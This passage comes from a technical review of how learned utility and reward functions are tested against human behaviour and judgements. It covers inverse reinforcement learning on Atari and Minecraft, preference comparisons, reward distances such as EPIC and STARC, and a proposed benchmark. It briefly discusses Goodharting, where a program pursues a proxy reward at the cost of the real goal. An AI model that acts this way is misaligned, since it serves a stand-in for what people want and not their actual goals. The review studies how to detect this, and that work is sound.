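| Asterix | 517 | 15,232 | 17,073 |
| Seaquest | 176 | 0 | 729 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,200 | 314 | 527 |
| Hero | 9,520 | 0 | 2.5 |

T-REX scored higher than copying in only eight of the 20 games, and scored zero in six. Adding gaze data improved its score in 15 games, but it still beat copying in only ten. In Breakout, training with gaze data made the reward network attend to the ball. More play sometimes lowered the score, as in Demon Attack, where T-REX without gaze data scored 3,846 after 30 minutes of play and 463 after 300.

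These results are less informative about hidden goals than they look, because both studies ranked the human recordings by their true scores and trained T-REX on that ranking. Someone who watches a person play without seeing the score has to work out the ranking themselves.

Beliaev and Pedarsani came closer to testing this. They trained on recordings of skilled human players from the Atari Grand Challenge without ranking them. Their method scored 123 in Space Invaders and 1,087 in Q\*bert, compared with 768 and 8,049 when it learned from a simulated expert. But the human recordings were screenshots from web browsers, and their colours and frame rate differed from those of the test games. Beliaev and Pedarsani blame this mismatch for the low scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the human behaviour itself was hard to interpret. Training on both sources gave the best results, 910 and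 9,336.

Players can also have goals other than a high score. *CrowdPlay*, by Gerstgrasser, Trivedi and Parkes, describes a system for collecting human play online, and the CrowdPlay Atari dataset contains over 300 hours of it. The researchers told some participants to keep their character on the left side of the screen and others to keep it on the right. The Farama Foundation's *CrowdPlay Usage Scenarios* suggests using such behaviour as a test case for IRL. A program that assumes everyone wants points would misread these players' goals, which the researchers know. It is hard to find an IRL study that has done this test.

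Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, recorded about 21 minutes of human driving in the racing game Trackmania. An AI model that can interpret images then estimated whether the car was in the middle of the road, moving forward or hitting a barrier. The researchers used these estimates to train an agent to drive and to predict the same three things. They kept the game's true state hidden during training and used it only for scoring.

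When Schmid and Frosio asked the agent to stay in the middle of the road, its predictions of whether the car would hit a barrier were right 91% of the time. Always predicting "no" would have done equally well, because the car hit a barrier only 9% of the time. The agent detected only 8% of those hits. Crashes, like falls into pits, matter a great deal but make up little of the recording.

The request had a modest effect. The agent spent 43% of its time in the middle when asked to stay there and 37% when asked to avoid it. An agent that copied the human driver spent 45% of its time there. The researchers also chose the three questions themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a program can discover what a driver cares about.

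### People as judges

People can also judge how an agent plays, either to train a reward or to grade the result. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents on seven Atari games using 5,500 human comparisons per game, then measured the agents' true scores. On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of comparisons from a program that knew the score. Human comparisons worked better than the program's in the racing game Enduro, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car.

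Ibarz and colleagues also got better results from the program's comparisons than from people's. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) found the opposite with crowd workers, who compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each of five games. In Breakout, agents trained on the workers' comparisons scored 33.5, while those trained on a program's comparisons scored 3.0 and those trained on the true reward scored 79.9. But in Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the differences in score between training on people's comparisons and on the program's were smaller than the variation between runs.

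Brown and colleagues measured human judgement more directly. They showed crowd workers pairs of recordings with a short description of the game's goal, and asked which recording showed better play. For each pair, they took the most common of six answers, and they dropped ties and pairs where most workers were unsure. The remaining answers agreed with the true score on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. When T-REX learned from these answers, it still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

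In all these studies, a disagreement with the score counts as the person's mistake. This makes sense if the question is who is winning, but if the aim is to learn what people want, the score may be wrong. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the judges in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments marked down deaths that did not lower the score.

Some tasks have no score. In a reply to Armstrong's 2020 request, Charlie Steiner said it was "a little dull" for a game's score to be a good proxy for human values. Steiner preferred games that involve taste, such as building a house in The Sims or, for something simpler, Color a Dinosaur. Murphy's program had no objective in Color a Dinosaur, but a person can still say which dinosaur looks better.

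The MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 set four tasks in Minecraft: find a cave, make a waterfall, pen some animals and build a house in a village. Entrants received written descriptions of the tasks and recordings of people doing them. Judges watched videos of two attempts at a time and chose the better one. Overall, human players did much better than the entries.

The raters judged what the entries did, and an entry didn't need to learn a utility function. Vinicius Goecks and colleagues won in 2021 with a system that combined learned components with hand-written rules. In a more recent Minecraft experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues also asked players to rate AssistanceZero's help, but the assistant had the scoring rule from the start.

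### Do programs infer as people do?

Psychologists have tested IRL-like models by comparing their inferences about what someone wants with people's own inferences. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people a figure moving through a maze and asked where it was heading. A model that assumed the figure was planning approximately rationally closely matched their answers. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman later studied how people interpret choices that aren't optimal.

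In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested such a model on simpler choices. Participants judged how strongly someone's choice of one bag of sweets from several suggested that the person liked sweet X. The model adds up the utilities of the sweets in each bag, assumes noisily rational choice with *β* = 1, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the utilities.

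In a simplified version, each sweet has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4, so its expected utility is 1.40 before anyone chooses. The choice then changes the estimate for X.

| Bag chosen | Bags passed over | Average utility of X afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 1.40 |
| X and A | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A, B | 1.56 |

The first choice gives no evidence about X, because both bags contain it. The second is weak evidence, because the person may have wanted A or just more sweets. Choosing X alone over two other bags is the strongest evidence of the four.

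Jern and colleagues asked 85 students to rank 47 such choices. About half of the students saw choices involving sweets. The rest saw choices involving electric shocks and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. After removing five outliers, the researchers compared the students' average ranking with the model's. The rank correlation was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. The researchers did not fit any of the model's parameters to the students' answers.

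They also tried predicting the rankings from ten simple features, such as how many sweets the person had passed up. This gave average correlations of 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks on choices held out from fitting. But for 21 of the 39 remaining students in the shock condition, a single feature predicted the individual's ranking at least as well as the full model did. So a model that closely matches the average may not describe how some individuals reason.

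In two further experiments, 160 participants judged which of two people liked X more. Their average answers went in the direction the model predicted in all eight comparisons. The last experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. If they do, seeing someone choose X over A several times should tell them no more than seeing it once. The 30 participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence, as a model of noisily rational choice predicts.

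Such tests show whether a program draws the same inferences as people, but not whether those inferences are correct. The people choosing the sweets were imaginary, so they had no real preferences to check the inferences against. An observer and a program could also make the same mistake. When the overconfident player jumps, both might assume that the player knows the odds and wrongly conclude that the player doesn't mind losing lives.

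A disagreement can still expose a flaw in the model. Jern and colleagues give the example of a commuter who drives instead of taking a red bus. If an identical blue bus is also available, their model infers a stronger preference for driving because the commuter has turned down two buses instead of one, but few people would draw that conclusion.

### Reward models for language systems

Developers usually test reward models for language systems on replies that someone has already judged. In most of RewardBench 2, which Saumya Malik and colleagues released in 2025, a reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

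Malik and colleagues also found that these scores were good predictors of how well a reward model picks the best of several replies, but less reliable predictors of how well it works in training. A reward model with a high score could still give poor results if it and the language model being trained came from different base models. Tien and colleagues' robots also did badly with rewards that had scored well in tests.

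### Human behaviour, hidden goals and unfamiliar outcomes

A test for an error like Mario's jump into the pit would need recordings of real people, a goal that the program can't see, and people's judgements of outcomes that aren't in the recordings. None of these tests combines all three. The Atari studies mostly use the score as the truth, and Jern and colleagues had people judge imaginary choosers. The BASALT contests came close, but they gave entrants a written description of each goal and rated only what the entries did.

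Newer benchmarks do test unfamiliar situations. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 text games with hidden and sometimes counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work doesn't. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. The best human player reached an average peak score of 84.3, against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best language model. Across all attempts, Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 and the human averaged 53.5.

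An AI system could rely on what it has read about Mario, but it can't do that with these games. However, the players receive a goal and an automatic score, so the benchmark measures how quickly they learn the rules. They don't have to work out what somebody else wants, and nobody judges whether a promotion earned by stealing lunch is a good outcome.

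## How can a learned utility function be scored against human judgements?

Suppose a learned utility function counts only progress, while the player values a life at 20 points. Mario clears the usual gap 60% of the time, so the function gives the jump 5.2 points and the safe route 4. The jump is worth −2.8 points to the player. We can score the function by letting a program act on it and measuring what the player loses, by comparing it with the player's true utility function, or by checking how often it ranks recordings the way the player does. These scores can differ widely for the same function.

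### What acting on the function costs

We can write regret, the true value lost by acting on the learned function, as

regret = *J*(*π*\*) − *J*(*π̂*).

Here *J* is a policy's average true return, *π*\* is the best policy and *π̂* is the policy that the learned function ranks highest. At the gap, the regret is 4 − (−2.8) = 6.8 points.

That figure means little until we know how much there was to lose. One remedy is to divide it by the regret of acting at random:

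normalised regret = (*J*(*π*\*) − *J*(*π̂*)) / (*J*(*π*\*) − *J*(random)).

Flipping a coin between the jump and the safe route is worth 0.6 points on average, so its regret is 3.4. Dividing the learned function's regret by this gives a normalised regret of 6.8 / 3.4 = 2, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues report 1 minus the normalised regret, which would give the jump a score of −1, and count anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

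The ratio depends on how bad random play is. Suppose Mario also has eight ways of walking straight into the pit, each worth −22. Random play is then worth −17.5, and the normalised regret of the same jump falls to 0.32, although the player loses the same amount as before.

Measuring regret requires training a program on the learned function, which can be slow. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) say that training one full-strength driver for the racing game takes about ten days with a data-centre GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that a bad result may come from the training rather than the function, and that a good result may not hold if circumstances change. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the function ranks them A, C, B.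 The program goes to A, so its regret is zero. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the person's last choice.

### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the two reward functions directly, without training anything. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards but not the best policy. It replaces each reward with

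*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[*γR*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − *γR*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)],

where *S*, *S*′ and *A* are states and actions drawn at random. The average reward for leaving *s* contains the potential of *s*, so subtracting it cancels that potential. The next state's potential cancels in the same way. EPIC then computes the correlation *ρ* between the two adjusted functions over a chosen sample of moves, and the distance is √((1 − *ρ*)/2). It is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for opposite ones.

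At the gap, the three outcomes are clearing it, taking the safe route and falling. The player values them at 10, 4 and −22, while the learned function assigns them 10, 4 and −2. The shaping correction is the same for all three, so it doesn't affect the correlation. If the sample contains each outcome equally often, *ρ* is 0.94 and the distance is only 0.17, even though the function picks the wrong action. If the sample contains no falls, the distance is 0.

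Gleave and colleagues built a reward function, called "Mirage", to exploit this weakness. In their test, a program steers a point around a wall to a goal. The Mirage reward is higher near a false goal than at the real one, and matches the true reward everywhere else. They measured how far Mirage and several learned functions were from the true reward, using moves from random play, expert play and a mixture. They then trained programs on each function and scored the programs by the true reward.

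| Reward function | Distance, random play | Distance, expert play | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

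Except for Mirage, functions with a small distance had a good return, and this also held in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The policy that adversarial IRL trained alongside its reward had a return of −5.4, so rolling out that policy would have hidden the problem that EPIC found. But random and expert play rarely went near the false goal, and on those samples Mirage looked better than any learned function.

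EPIC also comes with a limit on regret:

regret ≤ 16*K*‖*R*‖ × distance / (1 − *γ*),

where ‖*R*‖ is the size of the true reward. *K* is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the sample, and it can't be less than 1. With *γ* = 0.9, the multiplier is at least 160, so a distance of 0.17 guarantees only that the regret is below some limit of at least 27 times the size of the reward. The guarantee is useful only for very small distances.

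To remove shaping, EPIC evaluates moves between any two states, even impossible ones. In Mario, it would ask for the reward for stepping from the first screen of level 1-1 to the last screen of 1-3. A learned function has seen nothing like that, so its answer could be anything. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of the game to draw *S*′ from the states that can follow *s*, and another state *S*″ from those that can follow *s*′. Their distance, DARD, replaces the correction in EPIC with

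E[*γR*(*s*′, *A*, *S*″) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − *γR*(*S*′, *A*, *S*″)].

The last term in DARD's formula can still involve impossible moves, but they are much closer to real ones. In a task with a robot arm, a program trained on a reward learned from labels scored 82, as good as one trained on the true reward, while a program trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored 33. On moves from random play, EPIC wrongly placed the comparison-based reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the label-based one. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the comparison-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one. DARD works badly when neighbouring moves all earn nearly the same reward, because it then mostly measures noise.

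Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further and average over the outcomes of each action. One version of their distance replaces each reward with

*c*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *S*′) − *V*(*s*) + *γV*(*S*′)],

where *S*′ is now drawn from the action's real outcomes and *V* is the value of some fixed policy, such as acting at random. It then scales both functions to the same length and measures how far apart they are.

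At the gap, the player's values for jumping and the safe route are −2.8 and 4. Subtracting the value of acting at random leaves −3.4 and 3.4. The same subtraction changes the learned function's values from 5.2 and 4 to 0.6 and −0.6. After scaling, the two functions are exact opposites, so the STARC distance between them is 2, the largest possible. Their EPIC distance was small because it depends on how the functions value outcomes, while the STARC distance depends on how they value the choices.

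This has its own drawback. If the player valued a life at 3.1 points, the jump would be worth 3.96 and the distance would still be 2, even though the wrong choice would lose only 0.04 points. STARC also treats all reward functions that give the jump an average of −2.8 as equal at this gap, including the one that rewards falling. That is right if the gap never changes, but EPIC's stricter comparison is safer if Mario's chance of clearing the gap might change.

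Skalse and colleagues proved that the STARC distance is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies the same way. They also proved that it limits regret from both sides. Suppose the learned function rates policy *π*₂ at least as highly as *π*₁. Then the true value lost by switching from *π*₁ to *π*₂ is at most

*U* × (max *J* − min *J*) × distance,

where *J* is the true return and *U* is a constant for the environment. A matching lower limit says that some such switch loses at least a fixed fraction of the same product. To compare the distances in practice, they generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and checked how closely each distance tracked regret.

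| Distance | Differences it ignores | Proven limits on regret | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scale and shaping | Upper limit, for the best policies | 0.778 |
| DARD | Scale and shaping | None | 0.782 |
| STARC | Scale, shaping, and how an action's average reward is split among its outcomes | Upper and lower limits, for all policies | 0.856 |

In larger environments, researchers have to estimate STARC from samples, which adds noise. On the robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 when it should have been 0. The estimates still put five reward functions in the expected order.

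All three distances need the true reward function. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's creators could learn a stand-in from a very large set of human data and compare other functions with it. If the stand-in is within *ε* of the true function, another function's distance from the true one is at most its distance from the stand-in plus *ε*. But nobody can measure *ε* for a person's values, and if the stand-in was learned by misinterpreting the player's mistakes, other functions learned with the same misinterpretation would score better for it.

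### Agreement on judged pairs

A person who can't write down their utility function can usually say which of two recordings is better. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of judged pairs that the function ranks as the person did. But people often find two recordings equally good, and accuracy has no obvious way to treat these ties.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a standard measure of agreement between rankings, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

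(*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀)).

*P* is the number of pairs on which the function and the person agree, and *Q* the number on which they disagree. *X*₀ is the number of pairs that only the function ties, and *Y*₀ the number that only the person ties. The coefficient runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. If there are no ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1.

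Suppose a person judges ten pairs. The function matches the person's judgement on six, reverses it on two, ties one pair that the person ranks, and ranks one pair that the person ties. The coefficient is (6 − 2) / √(9 × 9) = 0.44. A function that gives everything the same score, which fits any behaviour under many IRL methods, ties every pair. The formula then gives 0/0, so the coefficient is undefined for that function.

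The items in a pair can be gambles as well as single recordings. In one of Muslimani and colleagues' examples, a reward function gives a car 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is therefore worth 4 points, more than staying parked, but most people would rather leave the car parked. The four options make six pairs, and the function ranks the other five correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

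The function that counts only progress has the same kind of error. It correctly ranks clearing the gap above the safe route and the safe route above falling, so it would get a perfect score on a test with only those three outcomes. The error shows up when somebody compares the safe route with attempting the jump, which could end in either clearing the gap or falling.

Rescaling the rewards doesn't affect the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues proved that shaping doesn't affect it either, provided the recordings in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. The earlier chain of states A and B shows why the starting states matter. Before shaping, going from B to the end returned 10 points and going from A through B returned 9. After shaping, the returns were 5 and 7, which reversed the ranking of the two recordings even though the best policy stayed the same.

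### Does the coefficient help people choose rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who worked on reinforcement learning, using a small grid game in which an animal must find food and water. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 recordings, then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better programs 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% when a chart showed where the rankings differed. They also found the work less demanding with this extra information. But the expert ranking came from the game's own measure of success, so the study doesn't show how well the coefficient works with a person's less consistent judgements.

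A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), did use a person's judgements. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All of them could see the return that their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Programs trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time (standard error 18 points), against 20% (standard error 20 points) for the other five. The second group would have the same mean and standard error if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did, so a single participant could have changed the result a good deal.

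Participants changed their weights more than 40 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward functions to raise the coefficient automatically. Counting agreements gives a program nothing to adjust gradually, so they replaced the count with the average of

*y* × tanh(*α*(*G*₁ − *G*₂)),

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the learned returns of the two recordings and *y* is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. In Lunar Lander, the resulting rewards led to a success rate of 70%, compared with 50% for the usual Bradley–Terry training, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

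The tanh curve flattens out, so pairs that the function ranks badly wrong have little effect on training. This helps if the judge made mistakes on those pairs. But if they are the few pairs in which Mario dies, the judgements that matter most may have almost no effect. A function trained this way also needs to be tested on judged pairs that weren't used in training.

The number of judged pairs matters too. Ma and colleagues had a language model write reward functions for Gran Turismo and used the coefficient to discard poor ones before training. An AI model that interprets video supplied the judgements by comparing drivers from earlier rounds. The coefficient predicted which reward functions would produce the preferred drivers comfortably better than guessing only with about 100 judgements. Their system collected ten per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that the filter had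 probably contributed little.

Sampling error alone would make ten judgements too few. A function that is right 80% of the time has a coefficient of 0.6, and one that is right 70% of the time has a coefficient of 0.4. With ten independent pairs, the standard error for the first function is 0.25, so a test this small can easily rank the two in the wrong order. With 100 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.08.

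### An average that hides the pit

Suppose a player judges 100 pairs of Mario recordings, with no ties, and 20 of the pairs involve a death. The function that counts only progress might score as follows.

| Pairs | Ranked correctly | Accuracy | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 76 of 80 | 95% | 0.9 |
| Involving a death | 4 of 20 | 20% | −0.6 |
| All | 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.6 |

The function is wrong more often than right on the pairs with deaths, although the bottom row alone makes it look fairly good.

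The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent pairs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the overall accuracy this is 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. For the pairs with deaths it is 9 points, which gives an interval of about 8% to 42%. Twenty pairs are too few to measure the accuracy on deaths precisely, but enough to show that it is below chance.

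The formula behind these figures treats each pair as independent evidence. Twelve recordings make 66 pairs, but one unusual recording affects 11 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives for 66 pairs.

### How high could a perfect function score?

People make mistakes when they judge recordings, so even the player's true utility function would disagree with some of the answers. We can estimate how often this happens by having two people judge the same pairs.

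Suppose two people share an underlying judgement, and each independently gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². If they agree on 85% of pairs, *e* is about 0.08, so a function that always predicts the shared judgement would agree with either person about 92% of the time. In general, if they agree on a share *A* of the pairs, the ceiling on the function's expected agreement with either person is (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2.

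A function can therefore agree with a person more often than another person does, because it adds no mistakes of its own. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew Gran Turismo to compare drivers. The people agreed with each other 78.5% of the time, and the AI judge agreed with them 74.1% of the time. If the people's errors were independent, a judge that made no errors would have agreed with them 88% of the time. Ma and colleagues instead treat 78.5% as the upper limit, which makes the AI judge look nearly perfect.

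Judges' errors are often not independent. If both judges overlook the same brief collision, they agree but are both wrong. A function that accounted for the collision would score lower for doing so, while one that left it out could reach the ceiling.

The ceiling also helps to interpret low scores. When Ma and colleagues gave the AI judge only the videos, without the recorded states and actions, it agreed with people 63.0% of the time. The people had also judged from videos alone. Guessing would give 50%, so the AI judge's score was less than half of the way from chance to the rate at which people agreed with each other, and about a third of the way from chance to a ceiling of 88%.

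### What people compare when they judge clips

All these scores for judged pairs assume that people prefer the recording with the higher return (total reward), which is doubtful for short clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so it has the lower return, but most people would say it shows better driving.

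Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each clip departs from the best possible play. For a clip, this departure is

Σ (*V*\*(*s*ₜ) − *Q*\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)),

where *V*\* is the expected return from playing as well as possible from a state, and *Q*\* is the expected return from taking the recorded action and playing as well as possible afterwards. This is regret again, counted one action at a time. A clip of perfect play has a regret of 0, however little reward it contains.

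A third possibility is that people judge how much better or worse the player's prospects are at the end of the clip than at the start, counting any rewards along the way. This is close to Marklund and Van Roy's model, which uses the person's own estimate of what will follow. The models disagree about a clip in which Mario jumps the usual gap and happens to clear it.

| What the judge compares | Lucky jump | Safe route | Preferred clip |
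|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 10 | 4 | Jump |
| Change in prospects | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 4 = 0 | Jump |
| Departure from good play | 4 − (−2.8) = 6.8 | 4 − 4 = 0 | Safe route |

A judge who looks at the quality of decisions would prefer the safe route here, so the player's true utility function would lose a mark if we scored it by total reward. A program that learned from the judge's answers, assuming they reflect total reward, might conclude that clearing the gap is worth less than 4 points.

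Knox and colleagues proved that a program can recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one if it has unlimited comparisons based on departure from good play. Comparisons based on total reward don't guarantee this, for instance when the judge never makes mistakes. In a grid game, the departure model also predicted people's preferences better and led to better policies. But it assumes people can recognise good play, which is less likely in a game they don't know well.

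The problem disappears for complete playthroughs that begin in the same state, if chance plays no part. Each clip then includes all the consequences of its actions, so the clip with the highest total reward is also the one that departs least from good play. For shorter clips, researchers have to find out what the judges are comparing or try to influence it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence which preference model people follow when they choose between clips of behaviour. They taught participants the rewards in a delivery game, in which each move lost a point, a coin earned a point and reaching the destination earned 50. In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward while judging, 43 saw how far each clip departed from good play, and 42 saw neither. Showing either kind of information moved people's choices towards the model based on it, and programs generally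 needed fewer of these choices to learn a good reward function.

Nobody can display such numbers when the true reward is unknown, so the researchers also trained people to work them out. The training moved people's choices towards whichever model they had learned. But the rewards learned from the choices of people trained in total reward were comparatively poor, even when the learning program assumed that people judged by total reward. Training in total reward carried over to a new game, but training in departure from good play didn't, and the researchers suspect that departure was too tiring to calculate. Untrained people's choices in the new game were closer to the departure model than trained people's choices were to the total-reward model.

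Changing only the wording of the question also moved people's choices towards the intended model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings. The instructions given to judges can therefore affect a utility function's score. If one group is taught to add up rewards and another is only asked which path it prefers, the same function can score differently with each, even if both groups want the same things.

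## What should a benchmark for utility learning contain, and what would a high score show?

To compare two learned utility functions fairly, researchers have to use the same recordings, questions and judges for both. A benchmark fixes these in advance. A LessWrong reader called Murphy's work a benchmark for utility-function learning in 2013, but years later a user of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, was surprised to find that no standard benchmark existed.

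### A proposal from a forum

*All of P.'s Comments + Replies* includes part of a discussion thread in which a user called P. set out rules for such a benchmark. In the simplest version, people who have never played a certain video game try to get the highest score they can. They should be bad enough at it that copying them would give poor results. A program receives everything they saw and every button they pressed, but not their scores. It then plays the game itself, still without seeing the score, and the organisers count the points it earns.

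The newcomers make mistakes, so a program can do well only by working out what they were trying to do. The organisers also know the true reward exactly, since they told the players what to maximise. P. hoped this would give a direct measure of "Goodharting", which would show up as a lower score. Goodharting happens when a program pursues a stand-in for the real goal so hard that the real goal suffers.

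P. also described a harder version with two players, who see the game from different perspectives. The organisers train a model to imitate the first player as closely as possible, and the program under test plays as the second, without recordings or rewards. While playing, it has to work out what the imitated person wants, and then help them get it.

Lawrence Chan replied that benchmarks existed but there was no single standard one. IRL studies of video games already hide the score from the learner, at least when the demonstrators are programs. The Atari-HEAD and CrowdPlay datasets contain recordings of people playing. Chan guessed that there was little recent work because researchers had moved on to learning from comparisons and to language models.

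Most parts of P.'s test already exist, but together they don't quite meet its requirements. Atari-HEAD's players weren't clumsy newcomers, and T-REX learned from their recordings only with a ranking by true score. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant that can't see the plan of the house, is closest to the harder version. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on houses that weren't in its training. They also chose a task where some help, such as digging a foundation, requires little knowledge of the goal, and other help, such as adding the final decorations, requires a lot. But the assistant had trained on other houses with the reward available, which P.'s rules don't allow.

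### Games that give the goal away

A program could do well on P.'s simple test without learning anything from the recordings. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) point out in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that in many Atari games, a player who doesn't take the actions that lead to winning gets stuck or dies, so programs driven only by curiosity, with no reward, tend to score well. In Hopper, a simulated robot task, a program that received the same reward at every step reached about a third of an expert's score, because it could collect more reward by staying upright for longer, which also earns more points. The BASALT organisers chose Minecraft partly because people pursue so many different goals there that the game itself provides little information about which one is intended.

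Another problem with well-known games is that language models have been trained on text about them. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tested several models with 100 factual questions about each of four games, two official releases and two fan-made modifications. GPT-5.6-sol answered all 200 questions about the official games correctly, but only 58 of the 200 about the modified ones.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) found less sign that models had memorised Super Mario Bros. It asked models to put shuffled frames of level 1-1 in order, and only a few did moderately well, and those weren't reliably the better players. The paper ignored general knowledge, such as the fact that a "?" brick may contain a mushroom, because it doesn't reveal what comes later in the level. But in a test of utility learning, general knowledge is the main concern, because a model that has read about Mario knows that pits are bad before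 it sees any recordings.

### A fuller design

This section proposes a benchmark that could catch an error like the jump into the pit. Nobody has built it.

The games would be new. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, argue that a game is novel only if its rules, objects or objective are unknown at first. A new layout or setting isn't enough if the underlying structure is familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, requires each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. Its designers withhold the games' longer names, which might hint at the goal. People can solve each game in about 20 minutes, a convenient length for recording newcomers.

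The designers could also vary progress, score, time and lives separately. In a recording of ordinary Mario play, the character moves right, gains points, uses up time and stays alive, all at once, so a program can't tell which of these the player cares about. New levels could put the exit on the left, place coins in a dead end, stop the clock, or offer a shortcut that requires losing a life. Some levels would display the chance of clearing each gap, because otherwise a player who overestimates the odds looks just like one who doesn't mind dying.

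Some goals would go against expectations, as the rules do in the text games by Li and colleagues. For instance, the organisers could pay one group of players to collect coins and another to avoid them. A program that assumes coins are good, whatever the recordings show, would misread the second group.

Members of the public would supply the recordings, as they did for the human baselines in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In ARC Prize's games, both people and programs have to discover the goal, whereas in a utility benchmark the players would know what they want and only the program would have to find out. Each person would play twice, first for a goal that the organisers set and pay for, as in P.'s version, and then however they liked. The organisers would know the exact true reward in the first session, but only the player could say what they wanted in the second.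 The organisers would keep the failed attempts, so that the recordings include deaths.

Each entrant would submit a function that gives a number to any trajectory, and the organisers would freeze it before testing. If the function kept learning from the judges, their answers would repair its flaws as the test exposed them, which is what happened when Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training. With the function itself, and not just a program that plays, the organisers could also tell whether a bad move came from the objective or from a weak search.

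The players and a separate group of people would then judge pairs of trajectories. A player knows what they were attempting, while someone else may notice faults that the player excuses. The judges could answer that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The last answer allows for what Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preferential gaps, where a person prefers neither option but doesn't find them equally good either. Adding a small bonus to one trajectory can distinguish a gap from a tie. If the two are equally good, adding one coin to the first should make it better, but if they are incomparable, the coin may change nothing. A function that gives each trajectory a single number can represent a tie but not a gap.

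In BASALT, judges first saw examples of how good some attempts were. This probably makes their answers more consistent, but it also teaches them the organisers' standards. If the aim is to find out what the judges themselves think, they should practise on pairs without model answers.

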